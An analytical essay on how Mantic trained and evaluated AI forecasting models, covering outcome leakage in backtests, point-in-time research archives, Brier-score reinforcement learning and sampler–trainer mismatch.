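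Thinking Machines Lab doesn't discuss the issue in the March post. It describes the test questions as "unseen", which excludes identical questions but not different questions about the same event. It explains that Mantic chose this tournament over the one from autumn 2025 because the autumn questions did less to separate strong forecasters from weak ones. But the autumn tournament would also have overlapped with the training period. A cleaner experiment would have trained only on questions that resolved before April 2025, or tested on questions from 2026.

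The November test is better because all 200 questions have forecast dates after the model's stated cutoff. Some doubt remains about questions from the seven weeks between that cutoff and the model's release on 5 November (Thinking Machines, *Introducing Inkling 2 Small*, 2026), because for those we have to trust the stated cutoff. The lab that built the model supplied the cutoff date, which makes it more credible than a date from the model itself.

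The weakness of the November run is its training questions. The question about vessels in the Persian Gulf ends eleven weeks before the cutoff, so the model's original training data could include the answer. Mantic's research tools hide everything published after the forecast date, but they can't remove information already in the model's weights.

Even a vague memory of an outcome can greatly improve a forecast's score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models recall as moving a forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If recall closes a fraction w of the gap, the Brier score is multiplied by (1 − w)². For example, if a model would forecast 40% without recall and the event happens, its Brier score is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the score to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement that perfect recall would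 give. The November run used log scores on numerical questions, so these figures don't carry over, but a vague memory would still help.

In training, an attempt that follows a hunch from memory could beat one that researches the question well, and the update would reinforce the hunch. The model might learn to do less research or to give forecasts that are too narrow, which would hurt it on the test, where it has no memories to draw on. Recall in training therefore can't explain why the agent did about as well as Claude Fable 5.2, and the agent might even have done better without it. Recall could inflate the agent's measured progress on Mantic's own held-out questions, if those also came from before the cutoff. The caption of the chart that shows this progress doesn't give their dates.

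It's hard to say how much this matters. Zhang and Stadie argue that recall helps most when an outcome was surprising and widely reported. A ministry's latest count of ships is probably harder to remember than the winner of an election, so Mantic's focus on numerical questions may reduce recall somewhat. But Thinking Machines Lab doesn't mention recall or give an overall range of dates when describing the pool. Without that range, we also can't tell whether some training questions come from after 15 September, which would bring back the problem from March.

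*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it remembers isn't a reliable fix. If Mantic's model scored better on questions from before its cutoff, that wouldn't be enough to show that it remembered the answers. Models legitimately know more about the world as it was near their cutoff, so their forecasts get worse with time even when there is nothing to remember. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, and four of them still did significantly better on the older questions. They recommend looking for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose cutoff is earlier.

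Mantic could also train a second copy only on questions from after the cutoff and see whether it does better on the test. Public sites wouldn't supply enough questions. If the 3,900 usable ones from 2026 were spread evenly over the year to late November, only about 800 would fall in the last ten weeks. Mantic's question generator could supply the rest, but every question would have to resolve within those ten weeks, whereas Mantic sells forecasts up to a year ahead.

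## Researching a question and stating a probability

A resolved question is useful for training only if the system forecasts it using the evidence available on the original date. In the Mantic system that Thinking Machines Lab described in March, research agents gather that evidence, and a separate prediction model makes the forecast.

The post's example is "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?" The agents look for the news and background that a human forecaster would want to read. The system summarizes their findings in the prediction model's prompt, and the prediction model can't search for more. It writes out its reasoning and then uses a tool to describe when an attack might come, which gives the probability of an attack before the deadline. In March, Mantic trained only the prediction model, whereas the November agent does its own research.

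### What research adds

This two-phase design predates Mantic. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao et al., 2022) paired thousands of tournament questions with more than 200 GB of news sorted by date. For each question, software picked out ten articles published before the question closed, and a small language model read them and predicted the answer. The best version got 65% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 60% for a similar model without the articles and 92% for the human crowd.

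Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system much closer to today's. A language model broke each question into sub-questions and wrote search queries for them. A cheap model then discarded irrelevant articles and summarized the rest. The forecasting model read the 15 most relevant summaries, wrote arguments for both answers, weighed them and checked its forecast against historical base rates. On 914 test questions, the full system had a Brier score of 0.179, against 0.149 for the crowd.

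Research contributed more to that performance than training did. Removing fine-tuning worsened the score to 0.186, and removing research as well worsened it to 0.206, barely better than simply asking GPT-4.

Research also helps newer models. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested eight models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026, and research improved every model's average score. For GPT-6 Astra, the results convert to a Brier score of 0.209 without research and 0.173 with it. The models that read the most pages gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question and gained less than half as much as Kimi K3.

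On geopolitical questions like the Venezuela one, though, research helped little or made forecasts worse on average. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because news coverage of an open crisis is largely commentary and competing predictions. Across all subjects, research moved forecasts on 41 questions from worse than a 50% guess to better, and did the reverse on 11. Forecasts on another 76 questions were worse than a 50% guess with or without research.

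Forecasts also depend heavily on how the agents search. *One Shot Is Not Enough*, a hobbyist's account of entering a Metaculus bot tournament, describes a poor forecast on whether the US Supreme Court would agree to hear at least 10 new cases before 1 May 2026. The bot ran all its searches at once, learned that the Court takes about 70 cases a term, assumed a steady weekly rate and answered 76.4%. It couldn't open the Court's records, which would have shown a strong seasonal pattern. Two weeks before the deadline, the Court had taken only three cases, and the hobbyist thinks a good forecaster would have answered 10–15%.

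The hobbyist rebuilt the bot so that it reads each result before choosing the next search. This research can run to 25,000 words, so another model condenses it into a brief for the bot's ten forecasters. Sharp disagreements among the forecasters, which trigger a review, have fallen from 21% of questions to 6%. The evidence may have improved, or the shared brief may be pushing all ten towards the same answer. Mantic's summary carries a similar risk, since the prediction model can't recover anything the summary leaves out.

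### From scenarios to a probability

Halawi's system asked the model for a probability directly. Mantic's prediction model instead describes when the event will next happen, using what statisticians call a mixture model. It chooses several scenarios that could lead to the event, gives each a weight (the weights add up to 1), and gives each a probability distribution over the waiting time. The probability of the event by day T is then

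P(T) = w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + …

where w₁ is the weight of the first scenario and F₁(T) is the chance, under that scenario, that the event has happened by day T.

Suppose it is early October 2025, with 90 days left before the deadline, and the model picks two scenarios. In one, with a weight of 0.3, the crisis escalates and the average wait for an attack is 60 days. In the other, with a weight of 0.7, the stand-off drags on and the average wait is 1,000 days. If both waiting times follow an exponential distribution, the chance of an attack by day T is 1 − e^(−T/m), where m is the average wait. So:

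- Escalation contributes 0.3 × (1 − e^(−90/60)) = 0.3 × 0.777 = 0.233.
- The long stand-off contributes 0.7 × (1 − e^(−90/1000)) = 0.7 × 0.086 = 0.060.

The forecast is the sum, about 29%. The weights and waiting times are invented, and the exponential form is only an illustration, because Thinking Machines Lab doesn't specify what distributions Mantic uses. The exponential form assumes that until an attack happens, one is equally likely on any day. A different form could change the forecast. If the escalation scenario instead meant an attack was certain within 90 days, it would contribute its full 0.3 and the forecast would be 36%.

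The same curve gives a forecast for every other deadline. The last column shows a single exponential that agrees with the mixture at 90 days:

| Deadline | Escalation | Long stand-off | Mixture total | Single exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.8% | 2.1% | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| 90 days | 23.3% | 6.0% | 29.3% | 29.3% |
| 180 days | 28.5% | 11.5% | 40.0% | 50.1% |
| 365 days | 29.9% | 21.4% | 51.3% | 75.5% |

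The mixture and the single exponential diverge because the mixture includes the possibility that the crisis passes. If 90 days go by without an attack, the probability of being in the escalation scenario falls from 30% to about 9%, and the chance of an attack in the next 90 days is 15%. Under the single exponential, it would still be 29%.

Using one curve also keeps forecasts consistent. A model that answers separately about "before December" and "before 2026" might give the earlier deadline the higher probability, which is impossible with a single curve. It's less clear whether the mixture model improves accuracy. Mantic's March comparison removed the research and the tool together, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the difference in training gains.

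### How search engines leak the outcome

When Mantic forecasts a future event, its agents can search freely because nobody has reported the outcome yet. In training, the outcome is already public, so a search about Venezuela would now return reports of the attack, and the model could earn a high reward by copying the answer.

Later information still gets through when the search engine is told to return only older pages. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) set Google's date filter to the day each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened, and fetched about 100 pages per question. A third of the pages contained information from after that day. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41% at least one page revealed it directly. With DuckDuckGo, those two shares were 81% and 55%.

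The later information got in through several routes:

- Websites update old pages. A missile database first published in 2017 came up for a question from November 2021, but it listed launches up to 2023.
- Old articles carry links to new ones. A 2016 article about North Korea had a "related articles" box mentioning a missile launch in December 2023, which answered the question.
- Some dates are wrong. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
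- An omission can reveal the answer. CNN's timeline of the US–Iran conflict ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so there can't have been one by 2024.

Search rankings can also leak information about the future, even if every page is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results restricted to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A forecaster reading those results in a backtest (a test on past questions) would get a hint about which facts were going to matter.

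El Lahib and colleagues measured the effect on forecasts using gpt-oss-120b, the same model that Mantic trained in March. On 93 questions from 2025, it had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked heavily, which would look like the score of an excellent forecaster. The gap is close to a worst case, because they chose questions where at least one page revealed the answer and showed the model the leaky pages without the clean ones.

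*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a much lower rate of leaks, with a language model flagging only about 1.65% of search results. The model checked search snippets and the passages that the forecaster cited, whereas El Lahib and colleagues checked the pages themselves, which may explain part of the gap. Even at this lower rate, an agent that looked at 50 results would have a better-than-even chance of seeing at least one leak, if leaks were independent.

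The clean pages in El Lahib's experiment were almost useless, since the model scored 0.244 with no pages at all. Studies that closed off the live web suggest that research does help, though this result raises the possibility that it only seems to because of leaks. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models a fixed archive of Reddit posts, and eight improved. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 18.8 million news articles, and all 12 of its models improved. Both studies dropped questions that their archives covered poorly, so they probably overstate the typical benefit. Wang and colleagues didn't select questions this way, and their archive alone still gave about four fifths of the full gain from research.

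### Mantic's point-in-time tools

In November, Thinking Machines Lab described how Mantic deals with leaks. Mantic continuously collects news, economic statistics and other data from outside services and stores them in its own databases. During training, each question has a forecast date, and the agent's tools return only data that someone could have accessed by then, which Mantic calls point-in-time data.

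Wikipedia suits this approach because it keeps every past version of every article, with the time of each edit. Mantic has its own searchable copy of this complete history, which contains 1.32 TB of text. An agent forecasting from 1 October 2025 can read the article on Venezuela as it stood that day, without any later edits. Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells data services based on Wikipedia and its sister projects, lists Mantic as a user.

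The other reason for the databases is speed. Wikipedia's public interface searches only the current version of the site and supplies old versions one page at a time. Other data services also limit how fast a customer can make requests. Mantic estimated that the November training run, with its thousands of simultaneous attempts, would have taken around nine years within those limits. Finishing in a month would have required services more than 100 times as fast.

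Other teams have built similar archives. *FutureSim* (2026) uses 7.36 million news articles and disables web search. FutureSearch saves 10,000 to 20,000 web pages for each question at the time of the forecast.

An archive needs reliable dates to keep out later information. Wang and colleagues date each news page by when a crawler captured it, so the page can't contain anything later than its date. *Forecast-Dojo* relies first on the date in the page's own metadata, so later information could get in if a publisher edits an article after that date and the crawler captures the edited version. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't specify which kind of date Mantic uses for news.

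Economic and financial data need similar care because publishers revise old figures. Paleka and colleagues cite Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases now hold only the revised numbers, so a system asked to forecast as if it were 2000 would see figures that nobody had at the time.

Rankings are harder to fix. Mantic's Wikipedia search uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, so a search for "naval build-up" can find a passage about warships. If the embedding model was trained on text written after the forecast date, the search might rank old pages using knowledge of later events, much as Google did with Wuhan. Paleka and colleagues suggest using an older embedding model or simple word matching. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't name Mantic's embedding model, but any leak through rankings should matter much less than a page that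 reports the outcome.

The alternative to a private archive is to search the live web and screen the results. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) combines a search engine's date filter, date limits on other tools, a block on the websites that will settle the question, and a language model that checks each page for later information. Wang and colleagues also use a language model to screen pages, but they hide the forecasting question from it so that the outcome can't influence what it removes. The model withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. When they rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully, they found only 14 that had passed the screen but contained later information.

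Screening can also make a backtest too easy. Suppose an article from October 2025 argued that an attack on Venezuela was unlikely, and its publisher later added news of the attack. A screen would remove the whole article, including the original argument, which would have misled a forecaster at the time.

A private archive can also make a backtest harder than live forecasting, because live research reaches more sources. In Wang's study, adding screened web search to the archive substantially raised the gains in technology, health and culture. Questions in these fields often depend on company or regulator web pages that a news archive may lack. A system trained with only its own archive may therefore do better in live use if it can also search the web.

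### Checking a backtest for leaks

The most direct check is to read what the agents read. At this scale a language model has to do most of the reading, so people need to check its judgment. El Lahib and colleagues compared their model's severity ratings with human labels on 134 pages. The ratings were the same on 76% of the pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

*AIA Forecaster* estimates how much the leaks could matter by assuming the system has no skill on any question with a suspected leak. Suppose a system has an average Brier score of 0.15 over 100 questions, and 10 of them have suspected leaks and an average score of 0.05. Rescoring those 10 as 50% forecasts, at 0.25 each, raises the overall average to 0.17. If the system still beats its rivals at 0.17, the suspected leaks can't explain its lead.

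Another check is to change what the model can access. If it does well without any tools, its original training data may have included the outcomes. If it does much better with web search than with a securely dated archive, the web results may be leaking later information. In Wang's study, all eight models scored slightly higher with screened web search than with the archive. Giving a model both sources made no statistically significant difference over either one alone.

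These checks would all miss a leak through the choice of forecast date. The Venezuela question, like the one about civil war in Sudan, can resolve early only if the answer is yes. If a tester always sets the forecast date a week before the question resolves, a date long before the deadline reveals that the answer is yes. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by choosing dates based on the official deadline. Thinking Machines Lab doesn't explain how Mantic chose the forecast dates for its March questions.

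The March post also doesn't explain how Mantic kept later information out of its research. Mantic didn't describe its point-in-time databases until November. The published scores make leaks on the scale of El Lahib's Google test unlikely. Suppose the research had revealed the answer to 41% of the test questions, and gpt-oss-120b had given those answers a probability of 95%. Those questions would have contributed about 38 points to its average baseline score. Its average before training was 38.6, so it would have scored an average of only about 1 on the other questions, roughly the same as always saying 50%. By comparison, repeating the previous tournament's share of yes answers as the forecast for every question scored 22.3 across the whole test. This rough calculation can't rule out a smaller leak, which could have raised the scores of every model that used the same research.

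Forecasting future events avoids the problem because the outcomes don't exist yet. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, is skeptical of claims, based on backtests, that AI has matched superforecasters, partly because many of the papers making these claims acknowledge leaks. Mantic's results in the Metaculus Cup don't have this weakness, because its system submitted those forecasts before the questions resolved.

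## Training a model to predict from prepared research

The procedure that Mantic used to train its prediction model in March, as Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes it, amounts to this:

1. For each of about 10,000 training questions, the research agents gather evidence once, and Mantic stores the resulting prompt.
2. The model reads the prompt and makes eight separate attempts, each ending in a probability.
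3. Mantic's code looks up the outcome and gives each attempt a reward based on its Brier score.
4. The code subtracts the average reward of the eight attempts from each reward. The difference is the attempt's "advantage", which is positive if the attempt did better than the group's average.
5. Tinker changes the weights so that the text of attempts with positive advantages becomes more likely and the text of the others less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.
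6. The updated model makes the attempts for the next batch of questions.

Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an attempt contains one good argument and one bad one and ends in a good forecast, the update reinforces both. Only training on many questions can separate them, because good arguments should appear more often in attempts that score well.

### The model and its prompts

Of the models available on Tinker, Kimi K2.5 was the best forecaster before training and gpt-oss-120b was second. Mantic chose to train gpt-oss-120b because it was cheaper and faster. Costs add up quickly because one pass through 10,000 questions, with eight attempts at each, takes 80,000 attempts. Kimi K2.5 might have been more accurate after training, and Mantic listed training it as a possible next step.

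Storing the prompts also saves money, because the agents research each question once instead of once per attempt. The comparison within a group is fairer too, since all eight attempts start from the same evidence and none can score higher through a luckier search. But the model gets no practice at research, and the advantages carry no information about anything missing from the stored summary.

### One group of eight attempts

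Suppose the model answers the Venezuela question eight times, with forecasts of 20%, 25%, 30%, 35%, 40%, 45%, 55% and 70%. Suppose also that the reward is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

If the attack happens, the 70% attempt earns 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The eight attempts earn 0.616 on average, so the 70% attempt has an advantage of +0.294. If there is no attack, it earns 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 against an average of 0.816, so its advantage is −0.306. The table's last column shows each attempt's average advantage if the attack truly has a 30% chance, calculated as 0.3 times the yes column plus 0.7 times the no column.

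| Forecast | Advantage after a yes | Advantage after a no | Average if the true chance is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.256 | +0.144 | +0.024 |
| 25% | −0.179 | +0.121 | +0.031 |
| 30% | −0.106 | +0.094 | +0.034 |
| 35% | −0.039 | +0.061 | +0.031 |
| 40% | +0.024 | +0.024 | +0.024 |
| 45% | +0.081 | −0.019 | +0.011 |
| 55% | +0.181 | −0.119 | −0.029 |
| 70% | +0.294 | −0.306 | −0.126 |

On any single question, the update favors an extreme forecast, either 70% after a yes or 20% after a no. But over many similar questions, the 30% forecast scores best on average, as it should under a proper scoring rule.

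The 40% attempt gains whatever happens, because it equals the average of the eight forecasts. The Brier score penalizes large misses disproportionately, so a forecast at the group's average always scores better than the group does on average. Training should therefore also make the attempts more alike and the model less erratic.

Subtracting the group's average mainly reduces noise. Without it, all eight attempts would have positive rewards when the answer was no, and the update would make even the 70% attempt somewhat more likely. Such mistakes cancel out in the long run, but slowly. The subtraction doesn't change the update's average direction, and with eight attempts it shrinks the average update only to seven eighths of its size.

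The model learns nothing from a group in which all the rewards are equal, because every advantage is then zero. This often happens when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, as in training on mathematics. If each attempt has a 90% chance of being right, all eight in a group will be right 43% of the time. With the Brier score, two attempts at a question get the same reward only if they give the same probability. The mixture model probably helps, since it tends to produce figures like 29.3%, while a model that outputs a probability directly might produce 30% several times. Thinking Machines says Mantic could use groups of only eight because ties are rare.

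The batch size was 64. If that is the number of questions per update, each update used 512 attempts. The forecasting recipe that Thinking Machines offers Tinker users also has 512 attempts per update, but divides them into 32 attempts at each of 16 questions. Mantic's division makes sense for forecasting, because a surprising outcome affects every attempt at a question, and only more questions can average out that kind of luck. Mantic found that even larger batches tended to destabilize training, although by the same logic they should have made it steadier. Thinking Machines doesn't explain why.

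### Why Mantic doesn't divide by the standard deviation

Mantic's method is a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm. Unlike the original, it does not divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation would magnify tiny differences. Suppose four of the attempts produce forecasts of 30%, four produce forecasts of 31%, and the answer is yes. The rewards are 0.510 and 0.524, so the advantages are about −0.007 and +0.007. The standard deviation is also 0.007, so division turns the advantages into −1 and +1. In the group from the table, where forecasts differ by up to 50 points, division turns the 70% attempt's advantage into +1.7. A one-point disagreement, which may be pure chance, would then push the model more than half as hard as a 50-point disagreement. Without division, it pushes about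 1/42 as hard.

Division also removes the Brier score's incentive to forecast the true probability. Suppose an event has a true chance of 30%, and the model's forecasts all lie close to 30%. The update favors the higher forecasts if the event happens and the lower ones if it doesn't. Without division, the upward push is 7/3 times as strong as the downward push, because the Brier score changes faster when the miss is larger. But the event happens only three times for every seven times it doesn't, so the pushes cancel on average and the forecasts stay near 30%. Division makes the two pushes equally strong, so the more frequent downward pushes move the forecasts towards 0%. A score equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome has the same flaw.

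The effect is weaker when the forecasts are more spread out, but experiments suggest that it matters in practice. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended an earlier proof for yes/no questions to questions with several possible answers. They then trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without division. Division made both the Brier score and the log score progressively worse, whichever was the reward. The model picked the right answer about as often with division as without it. Almost all the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts were too extreme, as expected from the argument above.

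### Brier reward or log reward

Mantic found training more stable with the Brier score than with the log score. Thinking Machines suggests this could be because the Brier score stays between 0 and 1.

That might help when, for example, seven attempts give 30%, one gives 0.1%, and the event happens. With the Brier score as the reward, the outlier's advantage is −0.44, about one and a half times the largest advantage in the table's yes column. With the log score, it is −5.0, about eight times the largest log-score advantage for the table's eight forecasts, so a single careless attempt could dominate an update.

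Another team's experiment suggests that the choice made little difference to the final accuracy. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, whose co-authors include Philip Tetlock, used a set-up close to Mantic's. They trained gpt-oss-120b on Tinker, with eight attempts per question and no division by the standard deviation. They ran the training three times with each reward:

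| Average of three runs | Trained on log score | Trained on Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.1651 | 0.1662 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.513 | −0.524 |

The three Brier-trained runs had Brier scores from 0.1635 to 0.1682, so the gap in score between the two rewards is well within the variation between runs.

The explanation about bounded rewards could still be right, because Turtel and colleagues restricted every forecast to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which capped the log penalty at about 6.9. The log score may train models well as long as the penalty has some limit. Thinking Machines doesn't mention whether Mantic set a limit when it tried the log score.

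### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

A program called the sampler writes each attempt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and records the probability of each token it picks. The trainer, which updates the model's weights, processes the whole text at once and can compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens.

One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format that rounds 2.5 to 2. In this format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Real systems mostly use finer formats, but they add very many numbers, and the sampler and trainer may add them in different orders. The two programs can also differ in numerical precision, contain different bugs, or hold different versions of the weights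 if the sampler hasn't yet received the latest update.

Small errors like these can accumulate. Suppose that at some point in a sentence the only options are "likely" and "unlikely". The trainer gives each a probability of 50%, but the sampler gives "likely" 52%. Even if every attempt earned the same positive reward, so that there was nothing to learn, "likely" would appear in the data slightly too often, and the update would raise its probability. The sampler then receives the new weights and again gives "likely" two points more than the trainer does, so the next update raises the probability further. Marek and Ryabinin call this drift, and show that subtracting the group's average reward reduces it but doesn't remove it.

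The correction that Mantic used is importance sampling, a standard statistical method. It multiplies the advantage at each token by

(trainer's probability of the token) / (sampler's probability of the token).

In the example, "likely" gets a weight of 50/52 = 0.96 and "unlikely" gets 50/48 = 1.04. "Likely" still appears too often, but each appearance counts for less, which removes the drift. Thinking Machines' *Importance Sampling* documents Tinker's version, in which the trainer receives the sampler's recorded probabilities along with the text and computes the ratio.

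Weighting tokens by this ratio adds noise. If the sampler picks a token that it gave a 0.1% probability and the trainer would have given 1%, that token counts ten times as much. Many teams therefore cap the ratio, which reduces the noise but brings back some of the drift. Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed this method, called truncated importance sampling, after finding that vLLM and FSDP, a common open-source sampler and trainer, gave the same tokens different probabilities. Tinker's documented formula has no cap, and Thinking Machines doesn't say whether Mantic added one.

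How much this matters depends on the size of the mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin trained a 30-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and deliberately made the sampler less precise. Training was stable without correction when the loss of precision was mild. When the loss was more severe, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps, but training with truncated importance sampling stayed stable. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) cites a run at the company Fireworks that collapsed after about 20 steps, whereas a run whose sampler and trainer matched exactly stayed stable.

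Mantic found the mismatch on Tinker relatively small even before the correction, but Thinking Machines gives no measurements of it and no results from a run without the correction. The correction is sensible, but how much it contributed to Mantic's result is unknown.

### The test

Training raised the model's average baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8 on yes/no questions from the Q2 2025 Metaculus AI Benchmark tournament. Before training, the model scored below all the frontier models in the comparison. After training, it scored slightly above the best of them, Gemini 3 Pro.

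Mantic trained one version without the prepared research or the mixture-model tool. It gained about 3 points instead of 7 and never reached 38.6, the full version's score before training. The research and the tool together therefore added at least 3 points before training and more than 7 after it. The second figure is at least as large as the full version's gain from training, so a developer who has only a model and time for one improvement should probably start with the research and the tool.

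Thinking Machines suggests that the research and tool also help the training. A simple explanation is that they give the model more to learn. Without research, the model can learn how often events of a given kind happen and how to make better use of what it already knows. Research also lets it learn how much weight to give evidence such as a president's threat or a report of troop movements. Some of the extra gain may also come from practice with the tool, which the frontier models had to use without any practice.

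The AlphaBet experiments by Ye and colleagues show a similar split. The trained model's Brier score was better than the original model's by about 0.06 when both were given the same articles, and by 0.035 when both were given only the question. So more than half of the trained model's advantage in the first comparison didn't depend on reading the articles.

### How reliable is the result?

Thinking Machines doesn't report the number of test questions or a margin of error with the scores. The tournament had 348 questions, 58% of them yes/no, so the test can't have included more than about 200.

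The experiment by Turtel and colleagues suggests roughly how noisy a test of that size would be. On 965 questions, training gpt-oss-120b on the Brier score improved its average Brier score by 0.021, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.012 to 0.031. On 200 questions, the interval would be about 2.2 times as wide, running from roughly zero to 0.043. Mantic's improvement was somewhat larger, at 7.2 baseline points against about 5.8 for Turtel and colleagues when their log scores are converted. If the two tests were equally noisy, Mantic's gain would be barely distinguishable from zero.

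The chart of Mantic's test score rising during training adds less evidence than it might seem to, because every point on the curve comes from the same questions. If the trained model happened to suit those questions, the whole curve would be too high.

Even so, the improvement is probably real. A separate team trained the same model with nearly the same method, tested it on about five times as many questions, and got a similar gain.

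The lead over Gemini 3 Pro is much less certain. Random variation in training alone can change a score by about as much as a marginal lead. The three Brier-trained models from Turtel and colleagues differed by up to one baseline point despite having the same data and settings. Chance in which questions were chosen adds considerably more uncertainty, and the overlap between Mantic's training and test periods may also have favored its model. The result supports only the claim that Mantic's model was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro on this test. That is still impressive for a cheaper model that began well behind, and a model with equal accuracy but different errors can be valuable in an ensemble.

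Mantic's choice of test questions is also a concern. It passed over the autumn 2025 tournament because it took the narrow spread of scores as a sign of lower-quality questions. That can be a good reason, because a test can't measure skill if the outcomes are mostly luck. But scores also bunch together when weaker forecasters catch up, and in that case the newer tournament would have been an informative test. The choice would be more worrying if Mantic had already seen its trained model's results on the autumn questions, because it might have judged them to be bad questions if training made little difference. Nothing suggests that this happened, but publishing results for both tournaments would have ruled it out.

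Using an older tournament also limited which models could be compared, because Mantic rightly included only those with knowledge cutoffs before the tournament. Newer models have since overtaken Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### Where training stopped helping

Mantic kept training the model after it reached its final score, but the score didn't improve further. The apparent plateau could partly be noise. In the example run that Thinking Machines publishes with its forecasting recipe, Qwen3.8-27B started with an average reward of 0.800 on questions outside the training set. The reward rose to 0.826 by step 64, fell to 0.807 by step 96 and then reached 0.829 by step 128. Someone who stopped that run at step 96 could have concluded that further training was harmful.

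How a developer picks the final model also matters when scores fluctuate like this. If Mantic saved several versions during training and reported the one with the best test score, the 45.8 probably overstates the model's accuracy slightly, because the best of several noisy scores usually owes something to luck. The standard precaution is to choose the version using a separate set of questions. Thinking Machines doesn't mention such a set for the March run.

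If the plateau was real, the model may have learned most of what 10,000 questions could teach it. Mantic planned to write harder questions. The evidence in the stored prompts also limits how well the model can predict, no matter how long it trains on them. Mantic also proposed letting the model look up information during training, so that the reward could improve its research as well as its predictions.

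## Training an agent that does its own research

In November, Mantic added research to the training loop, as it had proposed in March. A single model, Inkling 2 Small, learned to gather evidence and make the forecast in one rollout.

In each rollout, the agent gets a question and tools for looking up point-in-time data, running code, and submitting a probability distribution as its answer. It chooses its own searches and decides when it has read enough. For the question about vessels in the Persian Gulf, it might find the Japanese ministry's earlier counts, write a few lines of code to see how fast the number has been changing, check the news for anything that could speed up departures, and submit a distribution centred a little below the latest count.

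Training can therefore improve the research. The agent can now search for different things in each attempt at the same question, and the update makes the search queries of the better attempts more likely, along with their reasoning. But credit becomes harder to assign, because one score at the end covers a much longer chain of decisions. A careless search that happens to precede a good forecast gets the same credit as a thorough one. Training also requires more research. With eight attempts per question, as in March, one pass through the pool of 45,000 questions would take 360,000 rounds of research instead of 45,000.

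### The starting model

Inkling 2 Small has 594 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 17 billion of them, about 3%, for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its network contains many sub-networks and activates a few at a time. Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, so the model needs much less computation than a conventional model of the same size, although the machines running it still have to hold all 594 billion parameters in memory.

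Thinking Machines had already trained the model with reinforcement learning on hundreds of thousands of long coding tasks, which gave it extensive training in using tools over many steps before Mantic began working with it. It isn't one of the strongest models overall. In a test of optimizing programs for graphics processors, it solved an average of 54 of 69 tasks, compared with 63 for GPT-6 Astra. If it forecasts as well as a frontier model, general ability probably doesn't fully explain why.

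Mantic's results appeared 19 days after the model's release, so either the training and testing took less than three weeks or Mantic had early access. Early access would be unsurprising given Mantic's ties to Thinking Machines Lab.

### Keeping thousands of attempts running

Synchronous training is the simplest way to run reinforcement learning. The model makes a batch of attempts, and the trainer waits for all of them to finish before updating the weights. This wastes a lot of time when some attempts take much longer than others. If most attempts in a batch take 5 minutes and the slowest takes 20, most of the machines are idle for 15 of those 20 minutes.

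A lot of processor time is wasted even when the model does no research. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, gives the example of a 32-billion-parameter model writing attempts of 32,000 tokens each. A single batch can take hours, and the processors reserved for training sit idle until it finishes. Research makes attempts even more uneven, because one may run two searches and another dozens.

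Asynchronous training removes the wait by having one group of processors generate attempts continuously and put the finished ones in a buffer, while another group takes attempts from the buffer and updates the weights. This design accounts for the threefold speed-up that Thinking Machines Lab reported. Tinker seems to have had enough capacity for the thousands of attempts that Mantic ran at once, since Thinking Machines' *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports that the service can handle tens of thousands of simultaneous requests per user.

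The disadvantage is that the model learns from attempts made by older versions of itself. For example, the trainer might update version 13 using an attempt by version 10, which may include choices that version 13 would rarely make. The importance-sampling correction that Mantic used in March helps here too, since it gives less weight to tokens that are less likely under the current version than under the older one.

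Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that this correction handles old weights well but handles numerical disagreements between the sampler and the trainer badly. The gap due to old weights changes smoothly, whereas the numerical disagreements fluctuate and persist despite the correction. Once the team made the sampler and trainer agree exactly, their model could learn from attempts 64 versions old on tool-use tasks. Training steps ran 2.4 times as fast as in synchronous training. Mantic's threefold speed-up is therefore plausible, though it refers to the running time of whole experiments and doesn't measure whether the resulting model was any better.

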